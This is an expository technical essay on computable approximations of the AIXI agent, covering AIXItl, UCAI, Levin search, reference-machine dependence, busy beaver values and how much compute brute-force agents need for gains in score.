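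In *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability*, Hutter (2000) states that AIXItl's behaviour converges to AIXI's as all three limits grow. In the 2003 paper, he only expects this to happen "in some sense". For any given history, the highest claim converges to the best possible value, because the candidates eventually include the truncated searches described above. But the actions need not converge, because Leike and Hutter showed that, on some reference machines, versions of AIXI are not limit computable.

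### Objections to the construction

Some valid programs have no proof of their validity, or only a proof longer than l_P. Consider a program that makes a modest claim in every cycle unless the cycle number is even, above 2, and not the sum of two primes, in which case it claims a billion. If no such number exists, the program never overclaims, but mathematicians have not been able to prove this. AIXItl would reject the program however good its actions were.

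Hutter answers that a program can include its own check. In each cycle it verifies that its claim is low enough, and if it cannot, it claims 0. Such a program is easy to prove valid from its structure, even if nobody could prove in advance that each check will succeed. However, the check uses some of the program's t steps, and the program loses the vote whenever it fails to finish in time.

A more serious problem is that a program may act well but be unable to justify a high claim. The third candidate in the table has the best policy, yet AIXItl passes it over because it claims 0.75 instead of 1.05. Similarly, an experienced chess player may see a strong move at once but be unable to prove how often it wins. Hutter doubts that, beyond a certain level of complexity, a program could find good actions without somehow justifying them. But he concedes that the program may not be able to turn this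 justification into an estimate of expected reward under the universal prior in a reasonable time. This is a large concession, because to make any claim above 0, a candidate must show that some environment programs reproduce the entire history, and roughly how long they are. A policy that works well in practice may never produce this information.

A proof can sometimes reduce the computation a candidate needs to justify its claim. Suppose an environment displays the digits of π, which a short program can calculate slowly and a longer one quickly. The short program accounts for most of the weight, but it may be too slow for a candidate to run. If a proof shows that the two programs always give the same digits, a candidate can predict with the quick one and still base its claim on the weight of the short one.

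Hutter also sees a problem in switching between candidates. A claim describes the reward a candidate would get if it stayed in control, but AIXItl may replace it in the next cycle. The new candidate must then continue a strategy it did not start, which Hutter compares to taking over another player's game of chess. He expects little trouble when the environment consists of loosely connected episodes, because the agent can switch candidates between episodes. This reasoning does not cover environments in which one long plan determines most of the reward.

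Hutter also calls the factor 2^l itself "unreasonably large" and describes it as a known drawback of methods that run every program. If the shortest good policy is one kilobyte long, the factor is about 10^2466. *Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence* (2022) describes the resulting computation time as impossible in practice, particularly since approximating AIXI closely requires l to grow without limit. Hutter thought a direct implementation might work in toy environments, and suggested using genetic algorithms or better theorem provers to find candidate programs without trying them all. But he expected it to be very difficult to remove the factor without giving up universality.

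Hutter argues in defence of AIXItl that it turns the problem of AI into a purely computational one. If a program of l bits and t steps can outperform humans, and a short enough proof supports its claims, then AIXItl can outperform them too, though it takes longer by an enormous constant factor. This guarantee does not show that such a program exists at any particular l and t.

### UCAI: no limit on program length

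*Computable Variants of AIXI which are More Powerful than AIXItl* (Katayama, 2018) proposes Unlimited Computable AI (UCAI), an agent with no limit on program length. Like AIXI, UCAI averages over environments, but only those written in a language in which every program eventually stops. Some typed lambda calculi, which are simple formal programming languages, have this property. They cannot express every computation, but they can simulate a Turing machine up to any chosen time limit.

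With such a language, the agent can stop after running finitely many programs and know how large the remaining error is. In the toy case with a horizon of one, going left was worth 0.45 and going right 0.375. Suppose these are the totals from the programs run so far and no reward exceeds 1. Once the programs not yet run have a combined weight of less than 0.075, they cannot change which action is better, so the agent can go left. AIXI has no such stopping point, because it may never become clear whether the weight of a program like D counts.

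Katayama proves that UCAI can calculate the value of each action to any desired precision. This improves on limit computability, where the error stays unknown. Exact ties are still a problem, as they are for AIXI, so Katayama reduces each program's weight by a tiny random fraction, for example at most one part in 2^64. With these weights, the agent reaches a definite choice with probability 1. If it has to act by a deadline, it can pick at random among the actions still tied for best in the digits calculated so far.

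Katayama and *Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence* both describe AIXItl as limiting the length and running time of environment programs. The bounded mixture does this, whereas AIXItl limits policies. Katayama's results therefore show that UCAI is more powerful in that it covers more environments than the bounded mixture, but they do not show that it earns more reward than AIXItl.

The other qualification is that UCAI's predictions are computable, so by Putnam's argument some computable sequence defeats them. Katayama considers the restricted language sufficient for the real world. A physical environment can contain a computer that runs indefinitely, but the environment does not have to finish an arbitrary computation between one action and the next percept. A program that always stops can therefore describe each of these short intervals. This argument about physics is plausible,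 but relying on it means no longer claiming that UCAI can handle every computable environment.

UCAI runs long programs only when the shorter ones have not determined which action to choose, but Katayama says the amount of computation this saves is unpredictable. *Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence* concludes that UCAI has the same difficulty with computation time as AIXItl. Like the bounded mixture, UCAI plans over every possible future, so its computation time grows exponentially with the horizon.

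### Levin search and Hutter's fastest algorithm

The factor 2^l is older than AIXItl. In 1973 Leonid Levin published a general method for problems whose solutions are easy to check, such as finding the factors of a number. Levin later recalled that the idea came from work by Kolmogorov and Solomonoff, who had used Turing's universal machine to define complexity. Levin search runs all programs in parallel and gives a program of ℓ bits a share 2^(−ℓ) of the computing time. It checks every answer that a program produces and stops at the first correct one. If some program p would find and check a solution in time T, Levin search needs at most

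$$2^{\ell(p)}\cdot T$$

*AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers* (2025) describes this as only a constant factor longer than a specialised solver would take. The factor does not grow with the size of the problem, but it doubles with each extra bit in the solver's program. If a 20-bit program solves a problem in one second, Levin search is guaranteed to solve it within about 12 days. If the shortest program that solves it in one second has 40 bits, the limit is about 35,000 years.

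Levin search needs no proofs because it can check each answer directly. An agent cannot check an action this way, because the action's consequences may appear much later and depend on an environment the agent does not know. AIXItl therefore relies on claims and proofs instead.

Schaul and Schmidhuber, in *Towards Practical Universal Search*, report that the potentially huge slowdown has kept Levin search from much practical use. They reduce the slowdown by giving short codes to programs made of a few powerful instructions designed for the problem. Each bit saved halves the guaranteed time, but someone has to know beforehand which instructions are likely to help. Trevisan (2010), in *The Program-Enumeration Bottleneck in Average-Case Complexity Theory*, studies whether the dependence on program length could be polynomial instead of exponential.

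Hutter's work on AIXItl led him to another general method, which almost eliminates the multiplicative factor. Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, starts from a formal specification of a problem, such as a slow program that solves it. His algorithm does three things in parallel. It spends 10% of its time searching for proofs that some other program always gives the same answer within a stated time bound. Another 10% goes to calculating these time bounds for the input at hand. With the remaining 80%, it runs the program with the lowest bound found so far, restarting with twice as many steps whenever the program does not finish. For an input x, the total time is at most

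$$5\,t_p(x)+d_p\cdot\mathrm{time}_{t_p}(x)+c_p$$

Here p is any program that provably solves the problem within the time t_p(x), the middle term accounts for the time taken to calculate that bound, and d_p and c_p do not depend on x. If the bounds are quick to calculate, the algorithm is at most about five times slower on large enough inputs than the best program with such a proof.

For example, the standard way to multiply two n × n matrices takes about 2n³ steps. Nobody knows whether a method exists that takes only about n² log n. If one exists and has the required proofs, Hutter's algorithm already multiplies large matrices in about five times that many steps, even though nobody has discovered the method.

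The exponential computation time is now in the constants. The additive constant c_p grows as 2 to the power of the length of the proof, so for a proof of only 1,000 bits, about as long as a line of text, it exceeds 10^300 steps. Hutter writes that this approach would replace AIXItl's factor 2^l with an even larger additive constant. The approach also requires the problem to be formally specified, and he says it does not help at all with poorly specified ones.

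Hutter ends the 2002 paper by asking whether searching for asymptotically fastest programs will typically produce programs that are fast or slow on inputs of practical size. He thinks Levin search, the fastest known methods for multiplying matrices and his own algorithm suggest that they will be slow, but adds that this may only reflect "our inability to do better".

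## Whether a larger budget always gives a better agent

The algorithms that Genewein and colleagues have in mind are "guaranteed to improve with more compute and runtime". For the agents in this section, a larger budget means a higher limit l on the length of the programs an agent considers, or a higher limit t on their running time. A guarantee that the agent improves as these limits rise could mean at least four things:

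- Convergence: with a large enough budget, the agent's Legg–Hutter score comes as close as one likes to AIXI's.
- A rising minimum: some lower limit on the score goes up whenever the budget does.
- A score that never falls: the agent always scores at least as high as it did with a smaller budget.
- Better results in the agent's own environment: the agent earns more reward in the one environment it actually inhabits.

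Someone who pays for more computing probably cares most about how well the agent performs in its own environment, but most provable results concern convergence and the rising minimum.

### Why the minimum rises

Suppose an agent plans over only some of the computable environments, such as those whose programs have at most l bits and respond within t steps. The omitted weight is the share of the universal prior held by the environments it leaves out. Suppose also that total reward in any environment lies between 0 and 1, and that the agent can calculate exactly how much reward each policy would earn in each included environment. It then follows the policy with the highest weighted total over those environments.

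Write S for the set of included environments, w for their weights, Ω for the omitted weight, π_S for the agent's policy and π* for AIXI's. One part of AIXI's score comes from the included environments. This part cannot be higher than the agent's own total there, because the agent chose the best policy for exactly those environments. The other part comes from the omitted environments and is at most Ω, because no environment pays more than 1. Therefore

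$$\Upsilon(\pi^*)=\sum_{\mu\in S}w_\mu V^{\pi^*}_\mu+\sum_{\mu\notin S}w_\mu V^{\pi^*}_\mu\;\le\;\sum_{\mu\in S}w_\mu V^{\pi_S}_\mu+\Omega\;\le\;\Upsilon(\pi_S)+\Omega$$

The last step holds because the agent's rewards in the omitted environments are never negative. The agent therefore scores below AIXI by at most the total weight of those environments. If their total weight is 0.1, for example, the agent scores within 0.1 of AIXI.

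The guaranteed minimum is AIXI's score minus the omitted weight Ω, so it rises whenever the agent includes more environments. The same inequality shows that the agent's score converges to AIXI's as l and t grow. All the weights add up to at most 1, so the weight of programs longer than l bits approaches zero as l grows, and the agent includes slower programs as t grows. Programs that never respond are excluded at every budget, but no agent earns anything from them. The calculation can also be approximate. If the agent's estimate of each policy's total over the included environments is off by at most δ, its score is at most Ω + 2δ below AIXI's.

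However, nobody can calculate the omitted weight. It is at most 1 minus the included weight, but this bound does not approach zero, because some of the remainder belongs to programs that never respond, and the halting problem makes their share impossible to compute. The agent therefore gets closer to AIXI's score, but nobody can tell how close it is.

The inequality also applies only at the start of the agent's life. Later, the agent may see percepts that none of its included environments could have produced. The omitted environments then hold all the remaining weight, so the agent has no model to plan with. This does not contradict the inequality, because such histories have a combined weight of at most Ω at the start.

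Leike and Hutter's *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* gives another proof that computable agents can score arbitrarily close to AIXI. The agent follows a table of AIXI's actions for the first k cycles and can do anything afterwards. The table is finite, so the agent is computable. With the earlier discount of 0.9 per cycle, a table for 44 cycles comes within 1% of the maximum reward. With two possible percepts, that table has about 18 trillion entries. But no general method can fill in the entries and confirm that they are correct, so the proof shows that good computable agents exist without showing how to find them.

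### A score that falls

In the toy case with environments A, B and C, finding more environments never lowered the agent's score. That was a feature of the example. Suppose instead that there are four environments, and that the agent makes a single choice between actions a and b:

| Environment | Program length | Weight | Action a earns | Action b earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 bit | 1/2 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
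| Q | 2 bits | 1/4 | 0 | 1 |
| R | 3 bits | 1/8 | 1 | 0 |
| S | 3 bits | 1/8 | 1 | 0 |

Over all four environments, a scores 0.55 and b scores 0.45. An agent with a limit of l bits sees only part of this:

| Limit l | Total for a in included environments | Total for b in included environments | Choice | Score | Omitted weight | Guaranteed minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.20 | a | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
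| 2 | 0.30 | 0.45 | b | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.55 | 0.45 | a | 0.55 | 0 | 0.55 |

The guaranteed minimum rises from 0.05 to 0.30 to 0.55, but the score falls from 0.55 to 0.45 before it recovers. With one bit, the agent chooses a because of P, and a happens to do well in R and S too. With two bits, the agent also considers Q, which favours b, but not yet R or S. Raising the time limit can have the same effect if Q has a short program that runs slowly.

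The agent cannot prevent this by checking whether its score has fallen, because the score depends on environments it has not run yet. On P and Q alone, switching to b raises the score from 0.30 to 0.45. A researcher who tested the agent only on environments with short programs would also record a gain, although the true score had fallen.

Increasing the budget can lower the agent's score by at most the weight still omitted after the increase, because the earlier score was at most AIXI's and the new score is at least AIXI's minus that weight. Here the score falls by 0.10, and the limit is 0.25. As the omitted weight approaches zero, so does the largest possible fall, but there is no general way to tell when the falls have stopped.

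### The agent's own environment

In environment Q, the agent earns 0 with a limit of one bit, 1 with two bits, and 0 again with three. At three bits it is optimal on average across the four environments, but it earns the lowest possible reward in Q. AIXI would make the same choice, because Q's weight is too small to offset those of the other three environments.

Whatever the algorithm, if a larger budget changes what an agent does in a situation it could reach, the agent loses reward in some computable environment. Suppose the agent's action changes after some history. One can write a program that reproduces this history, then gives a reward of 1 forever if the agent takes the action it would have taken with the smaller budget, and 0 forever otherwise. This environment is computable because the history is finite. Leike and Hutter use this construction to prove that when all computable environments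 count, every policy is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. This holds even for a policy of doing nothing, so Pareto optimality does not distinguish AIXI from any other agent.

These environments may be rare under the prior, so one might expect a good approximation to do badly only in very unusual places. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, calculate how badly in the case of prediction. They measure a predictor by its log loss, the number of bits needed to encode the data with the predictor's probabilities. If a predictor's average loss is within η bits of the universal predictor's, its additional squared error is also of order η on average over all environments. In a single environment of complexity K, however, it can be of order

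$$\eta\cdot 2^{K}$$

and Li and Teng prove that there are infinitely many environments in which some such predictor does this badly.

The proof makes a good predictor worse after one unlikely string. Suppose the universal predictor gives a string a probability of one in a million, and the 1,000 predictions after it are replaced with coin flips. Each replacement adds at most one bit of loss when the string occurs, so the average loss rises by at most a thousandth of a bit. But in an environment that always produces this string, the predictor guesses blindly 1,000 times in a row. The result concerns predictors, which do not act, but an agent that plans with such a predictor would have no reliable predictions during those cycles.

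AIXI can also fail for a reason unrelated to computing power. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* presents a theorem by Laurent Orseau, who calls it the "good enough effect". In Orseau's environment, one action gives a reward of 1/2 in every cycle, while the other leads through a long stretch without reward. AIXI tries the second action for a while and eventually stops, because it no longer expects exploration to make up for the lost reward. If the environment then changes so that the second action leads to a reward of 1 in every cycle, AIXI never discovers the change and receives 1/2 less per cycle than it could, forever. An approximation with a larger compute budget comes closer to this behaviour.

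More exploration helps. An agent that uses Thompson sampling picks one environment at random according to its current weights, acts for a while as if that environment were the true one, and then picks again. Like BayesExp, it eventually does nearly as well as possible in every computable environment, in a suitable average sense. This improvement comes with more experience, not from a larger budget per decision. However, Leike and Hutter point out that BayesExp has to take actions that it knows are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. An agent can even meet the standard of near-optimal performance by falling into a trap, since acting optimally inside a trap may be easy although the reward there is very low.

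### The dogmatic prior

The results so far take the universal prior as given, but each reference machine defines a different one. Leike and Hutter construct reference machines whose priors make AIXI behave absurdly.

Their dogmatic prior makes AIXI follow any computable policy π one cares to name, such as always going left. They add one environment to the usual mixture ξ and give it a large weight. As long as the agent follows π, this environment produces exactly the percepts that ξ would. The first time the agent does anything else, it goes to "hell" and receives no reward ever again. If ν stands for the new environment and ε for a small number, the new mixture is

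$$\xi'=\tfrac12\,\nu+\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi$$

This prior is still universal, because every computable environment keeps some weight. It also satisfies Occam's razor on a machine where the punishing environment has a very short program.

Suppose ε is 0.01. The agent is then about 99% sure that departing from π will send it to hell. Even if a different action would earn the maximum reward of 1 in every other environment, the agent values that action at less than 0.01. If always going left is worth 0.02 on average, AIXI goes left, and it continues as long as its expected reward from doing so stays above ε.

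AIXI normally learns by eliminating environments that do not match its history. That does not work here, because ν and ξ predict the same percepts for as long as the agent obeys, so their relative weights never change. The agent could distinguish them only by disobeying, which it avoids because it expects low reward. More compute does not help, because it only lets the agent calculate more accurately that it should obey.

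Leike and Hutter give some consequences. Suppose an agent receives a reward of 1 for each bit it predicts correctly, and π gets only every third bit right. AIXI with a prior that is dogmatic about π also gets a third of the bits right, which is worse than tossing a coin. If it has several slot machines to choose from, it can keep playing one that pays something, however little, without trying the others. An agent with a horizon of one avoids this problem, at least when it predicts sequences, because it ignores any punishment that begins in the next cycle.

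A second construction, the indifference prior, applies to an agent with two actions and a finite lifetime of m cycles. Every program begins with m extra bits, one per cycle, and the machine swaps the agent's two actions whenever the bit for that cycle is 1. The agent doesn't know the coming bits and considers both values equally likely, so neither action is ever better than the other and every policy is optimal.

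### How far scores depend on the reference machine

The dogmatic prior also affects the Legg–Hutter score, which uses the same kind of weights. Leike and Hutter prove three results:

- For any machine used for scoring, there is another machine whose AIXI scores almost as low as any agent can.
- For any AIXI, there is a scoring machine on which it scores almost 0 while some other agent scores almost 1.
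- For any computable policy, there is a scoring machine on which its score is almost the highest possible.

The second result holds because AIXI's first action is fixed once its prior is fixed, so one can give nearly all the weight to an environment in which this action leads to hell and any other leads to heaven. The third result applies to a policy of doing nothing, which is almost the most intelligent policy on a suitable machine. Leike and Hutter conclude that the score is "entirely subjective" and that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence.

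These results concern machines chosen to make AIXI fail, and they do not show that an ordinary programming language would have the same effect. But the example with four environments shows that a small change not designed to make AIXI fail can also reverse a ranking. Suppose that on a second machine P takes two bits and Q takes one, so that their weights are swapped. Now a scores 0.40 and b scores 0.60. As its budget grows, an agent that still uses the first machine for its prior chooses a, then b, and finally converges to a, which is the worse action on the second machine. Its score on that machine goes from 0.40 to 0.60 and back to 0.40.

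The inequality for the omitted weight therefore also requires that the agent and the score use the same reference machine. Otherwise the shortfall can remain large even when the agent omits nothing.

### When a constant difference matters

The usual defence is that changing the reference machine adds at most a constant to program length, namely the length of a program that translates between the machines. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) gives the example of LISP and Python, where this program is an interpreter for one language written in the other. The notes add that the argument requires a machine that can run other machines' programs with only a fixed addition to their length. A universal machine that takes its programs as a long row of ones does not qualify, because a 20-bit program could become a million symbols long.

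*Realism about the external world* (2026) explains that the probabilities on two such machines differ by at most a constant factor. Researchers therefore treat the choice of machine as largely insignificant and prove theorems that hold for every machine. This works well for prediction. If one machine needs a 1,000-bit interpreter to run the other's programs, changing the machine raises the upper bound on the predictor's total squared error by about 350, spread over an endless sequence. The predictor receives the next bit regardless of what it predicted, so it can correct a bad prior.

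An agent sees only the results of the actions it takes, so a bad prior can stop it from taking the actions that would correct the prior. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI therefore cannot have an invariance theorem, which would guarantee that the choice of universal Turing machine makes only a limited difference. If one accepts only conclusions that hold for every choice of machine, little remains of the claim that AIXI is the most intelligent agent.

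If each environment's complexity differs by at most c bits between two reference machines, an agent's scores on them can differ by a factor of up to 2^c. With c = 10, an agent that scores 0.5 on one machine is guaranteed only about 0.0005 on the other. Since all scores lie between 0 and 1, this guarantee is practically useless.

Even a small translation constant between universal machines can allow a prior that makes the agent behave badly. On the machine with the dogmatic prior, every program from the ordinary machine needs at most −log₂ ε additional bits, or about seven bits if ε is 0.01. The number of bits needed to translate programs back to the ordinary machine depends mainly on the complexity of the policy and of the ordinary machine, so a simple dogma adds little. The indifference prior needs m additional bits, or a million for a lifetime of a million cycles. Requiring short translations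 between machines would therefore exclude the indifference prior for long lifetimes, but would not reliably exclude dogmatic priors.

A limited budget makes the constant matter more. An environment that takes l bits on one machine may take l + c on another, so an agent that runs every program may need 2^c times as much computing to reach it. For an interpreter of only 100 bits, that is a factor of about 10^30. Approximation errors can grow in a similar way. Li and Teng consider a predictor that is within η bits of the ideal for one prior, and then test it on another prior that raises no environment's weight by more than a factor C. The limit they prove for its average error is of order

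$$\log C+C\,\eta$$

An exact predictor has η = 0, which leaves only the logarithmic term. For a change of machine, that term is a multiple of the constant c. An approximate predictor also has the second term, in which C can grow exponentially with c.

In some cases, an agent can recover from any prior. In an ergodic environment, the agent can always get back to where it was, so no mistake is permanent. Leike and Hutter mention that a Bayesian agent becomes optimal if it considers only ergodic environments whose state it can fully observe and its horizon grows without limit. The constant matters most when the agent has little time or an early action can ruin everything.

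A natural reference machine would help, but nobody has found one. In 2010 Markus Müller tried to weight machines by how easily they simulate one another, and found that the weights do not settle on a stable distribution. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) places a prior over the machines themselves. If this prior covers all universal machines, the resulting class of predictors is equivalent to the one obtained from single machines, so averaging over machines does not remove the choice. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) suggests that everyone agree on one machine as a "Schelling point", an option people settle on because they expect others to do the same. This would keep the constants small and make results comparable, but it would not ensure that the environments an agent meets have short programs on the agreed machine.

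### Which guarantees survive

As an agent averages over more environments, its guaranteed minimum score rises and its actual score converges to AIXI's, provided that its calculations become exact and the score uses the agent's own reference machine. The score can fall along the way, but by no more than the total weight of the environments the agent still omits. A larger budget doesn't guarantee that the agent will do better in the environment it is actually in, and no agent whose behaviour changes with its budget can be guaranteed to do better in every computable environment.

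AIXItl needs a further condition, because it only uses programs that it can prove never overclaim. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* constructs a reference machine on which AIXItl finds no such proofs. While running each program, the machine searches for a contradiction in arithmetic, and if it found one, every program's claim would be too high. If arithmetic is consistent, the search finds nothing and the machine behaves like an ordinary one. But Kurt Gödel showed that arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency, so a proof system based on it cannot rule out that the search will succeed, and AIXItl has no candidates at any budget.

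The thesis calls AIXItl "needlessly complicated" and recommends the simpler approach of running the procedure that approximates an ε-optimal AIXI in the limit and stopping it after a fixed amount of computing. This approach requires no proofs and does converge as the budget grows.

Genewein and colleagues' statement is therefore correct if "improve" refers to convergence or to the guaranteed minimum. They also acknowledge that AIXI does not earn the highest reward in every environment, and that the choice of reference machine may matter in practice. Their statement does not imply that each increase in computing makes an agent better, even on average. An increase can reduce performance by at most the weight still omitted, so the practical value of the guarantee depends on how fast that weight shrinks.

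## How fast compute must grow for a linear gain

An agent that plans over bounded environments scores below AIXI by at most the total weight of the environments it omits, so more compute helps only as far as it reduces that weight. Brute-force planning runs each of about 2^l programs for up to t steps on each of (|A|·|E|)^h possible futures. The compute per decision is the product of these three numbers, so it grows linearly with t but exponentially with l and h.

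### Program length and planning

Raising the length limit by one bit doubles the number of programs, and so doubles the compute required. Ten more bits require about a thousand times as much compute, and 100 more bits require about 10^30 times as much.

Planning one step further multiplies the number of possible futures. With 4 actions and 16 percepts, each future branches into 64, or 2^6, so one more step increases the compute needed by as much as six more bits of program length. Planning ten steps ahead instead of one takes about 10^16 times as much compute. The increase is far larger with richer percepts. A black-and-white image of ten by ten pixels can take 2^100 forms, so for an agent that examined every future, a single step would increase compute by as much as more than 100 extra bits of program length.

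Although both factors grow exponentially, one can calculate in advance how much compute the next bit or the next step will require, which is not possible for running time.

### Running time and the busy beaver

Some short programs run for a very long time before they respond. To include every program of up to l bits that ever responds, the agent needs a time limit at least as long as the slowest of them takes. A computable formula for a sufficient limit could be used to solve the halting problem, so the required limit outgrows 2^l, 2^(2^l) and every other computable function of l.

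Tibor Radó gave this growth a concrete form in 1962 with the busy beaver game, in which players look for very small Turing machines that run as long as possible before they stop. Each machine starts on a tape full of zeros, reads and writes ones and zeros, and follows a table with one rule for each combination of internal state and symbol. S(n) is the largest number of steps that a machine with n states can take before stopping. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) gives the values below. The middle column shows how many bits are needed to give each n-state table its own number.

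| States | Bits per machine | Longest run before stopping |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 1 |
| 2 | 13 | 6 |
| 3 | 23 | 21 |
| 4 | 33 | 107 |
| 5 | 44 | 47,176,870 |
| 6 | 56 | more than 2↑↑↑5 |

The arrows are Donald Knuth's notation for repeated exponentiation. 2↑↑4 is a tower of four twos, 2^(2^(2^2)), which equals 65,536. 2↑↑↑5 is a tower of twos whose height is the value of a tower of 65,536 twos. Going from five states to six adds 12 bits to the description and increases the longest run from 47 million steps to a number too large to write out in digits.

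Radó wrote in 1963 that finding the busy beaver value for four states seemed "entirely hopeless at present". Allen Brady published a proof of that value 20 years later, and bbchallenge, an online collaboration of mostly amateurs, proved the value for five states in spring 2024. The bbchallenge proof, checked by the formal proof program Coq, decides whether each of 181,385,789 machines stops. General methods settled all but 13. One of the 13 behaves chaotically for more than 5.41 × 10^51 steps before it enters a loop, so running it could not have shown that it never stops.

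In November 1964 the best known lower bound on S(6) was 436 steps. The current record holder dates from June 2025, according to bbchallenge's *BB(6)*, but the exact value is still unknown. Finding it would require determining whether a machine called Antihydra ever stops. Antihydra's behaviour resembles the Collatz problem, which asks whether every starting number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, and triple it and add one when it is odd. Nobody has proved that it does. In October 2026 the Russian technology site iXBT reported, in *ИИ Google DeepMind самостоятельно вывел и доказал математические закономерности для 11 машин*, that a system based on Google's Gemini model had found and formally proved rules for 11 six-state machines. Each rule covers many steps at once, so they don't have to be simulated one by one, but it is still unknown whether any of the 11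 machines stops.

A larger machine, with 25 states, can carry out environment D's search from the first section, for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes. Anyone who knew S(25) could in principle settle whether such a number exists by running the machine for S(25) steps. Blanchard and colleagues also describe a machine with 748 states that stops only if the usual axioms of set theory contradict each other. If the axioms are consistent, they cannot prove that this machine runs forever, so they cannot determine S(748) or confirm that any particular time limit is long enough for machines of that size.

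In practice, an agent has to give up on slow programs. A limit of a million steps already cuts off the five-state champion.

### Why a powerful predictor cannot be simple

A time limit long enough for every halting n-bit program to finish is a very large number with a complexity of about n bits. If it had a much shorter description, a short program could use it to run every n-bit program up to that limit and then print a string that none of them prints. That string would have a complexity above n, which contradicts its having been printed by a program much shorter than n bits.

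Legg (2006) proves a similar result for predictors in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*. A predictor learns a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes on it. Legg shows that any computable predictor that learns every sequence of complexity up to n must have a complexity of at least n, apart from a constant. The proof uses Putnam's argument, in which the sequence that defeats a predictor is hardly more complex than the predictor. A 500-bit predictor therefore fails on some sequence with a complexity of little more than 500 bits, so it cannot learn every sequence of complexity up to 1,000 bits.

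Legg also describes a predictor that is about as simple as the theorem allows. It stores a single number, h, which counts the programs of up to n bits that produce output forever. After seeing k symbols, it runs all programs of up to n bits in parallel until h of them have each produced k + 1 symbols. It then predicts using the first of these, in a fixed order, whose output matches the data. It needs no time limit because it can stop once h programs have produced enough output. But h takes about n bits to write down, and no general method can calculate it, so an agent cannot obtain it by computing for longer.

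A brute-force predictor with fixed limits can be written as a short program. With l = 1,000 and t = 10^6, specifying the two limits takes only a few dozen bits. The predictor runs up to 2^1000 programs for every prediction, yet it fails to predict some sequence that is not much more complex than its own program.

The theorem is a worst-case result, which limits what it implies for the Legg–Hutter score. A predictor that fails on one sequence of complexity n misses only about 2^(−n) of the total weight. Legg also proves that sequences requiring a complex predictor are extremely slow to compute. One simple predictor learns every sequence whose nth symbol some program can produce in fewer than 2^n steps, for all large n. After n symbols, this predictor runs every program of up to n bits for 2^(n+1) steps each. For environments of reasonable speed, the difficulty is therefore the amount of computation.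 By the 49th symbol, the predictor needs more than 10^30 steps for a single prediction.

Legg also shows that for any consistent formal system there is a number m such that, for any n larger than m, the system cannot prove that any particular predictor learns every sequence of complexity up to n. He estimates that m is around 1,000 for reasonable systems. Both results also apply to computable reinforcement learners, because these learners have to predict rewards. Legg concludes that work on very general algorithms must at some point become mainly experimental.

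### What 10^30 operations can reach

Suppose an agent may use 10^30 operations per decision and allows each program 10^6 steps. It can then run 10^24 programs, or about 2^80, which is enough to include every program of up to about 80 bits. A computer that performs 10^18 operations per second would take about 32,000 years to make one such decision. Planning would require still more compute. With 4 actions and 16 percepts, looking ten steps ahead multiplies the work by 2^60, so the same 10^30 operations would cover only programs of up to about 20 bits.

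Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute grows about tenfold a year, which would extend the agent's reach by log₂ 10, or 3.3 bits, a year. Their estimate multiplies annual factors of about 1.5 for better hardware, 2.5 for higher spending, and 3 for better algorithms. The algorithmic factor measures progress in getting results from neural networks, which does not speed up running every program in turn. Without it, compute grows by a factor of 3.75 a year, and the agent gains 1.9 bits a year.

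Eighty bits is only ten characters of ordinary text, but some programs of that size can do a great deal. John Tromp's binary lambda calculus is a minimal programming language whose programs are strings of bits. In the online discussion *BusyBeaver(6) Is Quite Large* (2025), Tromp notes that a 49-bit program can produce a number larger than Graham's number, a bound from combinatorics that is itself vastly larger than 2↑↑↑5. He counts only 77,519,927,606 valid programs of up to 49 bits, about 2^36. The same computer could run each of them for a million steps in a total of less than a tenth of a second, but the million-step limit would stop the program that exceeds Graham's number long before it finished.

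Even at these lengths, nobody fully knows what programs can do. bbchallenge's monthly newsletter *TMBR* (2026) lists new record holders in Tromp's language for January 2026 at 61, 86, 90, 94, 96 and 100 bits.

Programs that do a recognisable task are often longer. A table for the 25-state machine that searches for an exception to the rule about primes takes about 333 bits. Another language may well have a shorter program for the same search, but if 333 bits were the minimum, brute force would need 2^253 (about 10^76) times the budget to reach it. At 1.9 bits a year, that increase would take about 130 years.

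### What could be linear

Genewein and colleagues write that brute force needs rapidly growing compute for linear gains in intelligence, but they do not say what unit those gains are measured in. The passage concerns the Legg–Hutter score, which cannot exceed 1, so the score cannot rise linearly forever, however much compute is used. An agent can gain 0.01 at most 100 times, and fewer if AIXI's own score is well below 1.

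Program length can increase without limit, but each additional bit doubles the compute required, so compute must grow exponentially for length to grow linearly. If we instead count the programs the agent includes, doubling the compute doubles the count, with no diminishing returns. Both measures describe the same enumeration of programs, and neither shows how much better the agent becomes.

The number of times the omitted weight has halved is a closer measure of performance. Each halving also halves the largest possible shortfall, and the halvings can go on indefinitely. The compute each one takes depends on how the prior spreads its weight over programs of different lengths.

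Take two simple priors, and keep the running time and the horizon fixed. In the first, all programs of length j together carry a weight of 2^(−j). In the second, they carry 1/(j(j+1)). Both sets of weights add up to 1. If the agent includes every program of up to l bits, the omitted weights are

$$\sum_{j>l}2^{-j}=2^{-l}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\sum_{j>l}\frac{1}{j(j+1)}=\frac{1}{l+1}$$

With the first prior, each additional bit halves the omitted weight and doubles the compute. With the second, the omitted weight is 1/40 at 39 bits and 1/80 at 79 bits, so this halving takes 40 more bits, or 2^40 times the compute. The table shows how much compute must grow for several gains. "Minimum" means the guaranteed minimum score, which is AIXI's score minus the omitted weight.

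| Gain | Length j carries 2^(−j) | Length j carries 1/(j(j+1)) |
|---|---|---|
| One more bit of program length | 2 times | 2 times |
| Minimum rises by 0.01 (omitted weight from 0.025 to 0.015) | 1.7 times | 10^8 times |
| Minimum rises by 0.01 again (from 0.015 to 0.005) | 3 times | 10^40 times |
| Omitted weight halves (from 1/40 to 1/80) | 2 times | 10^12 times |
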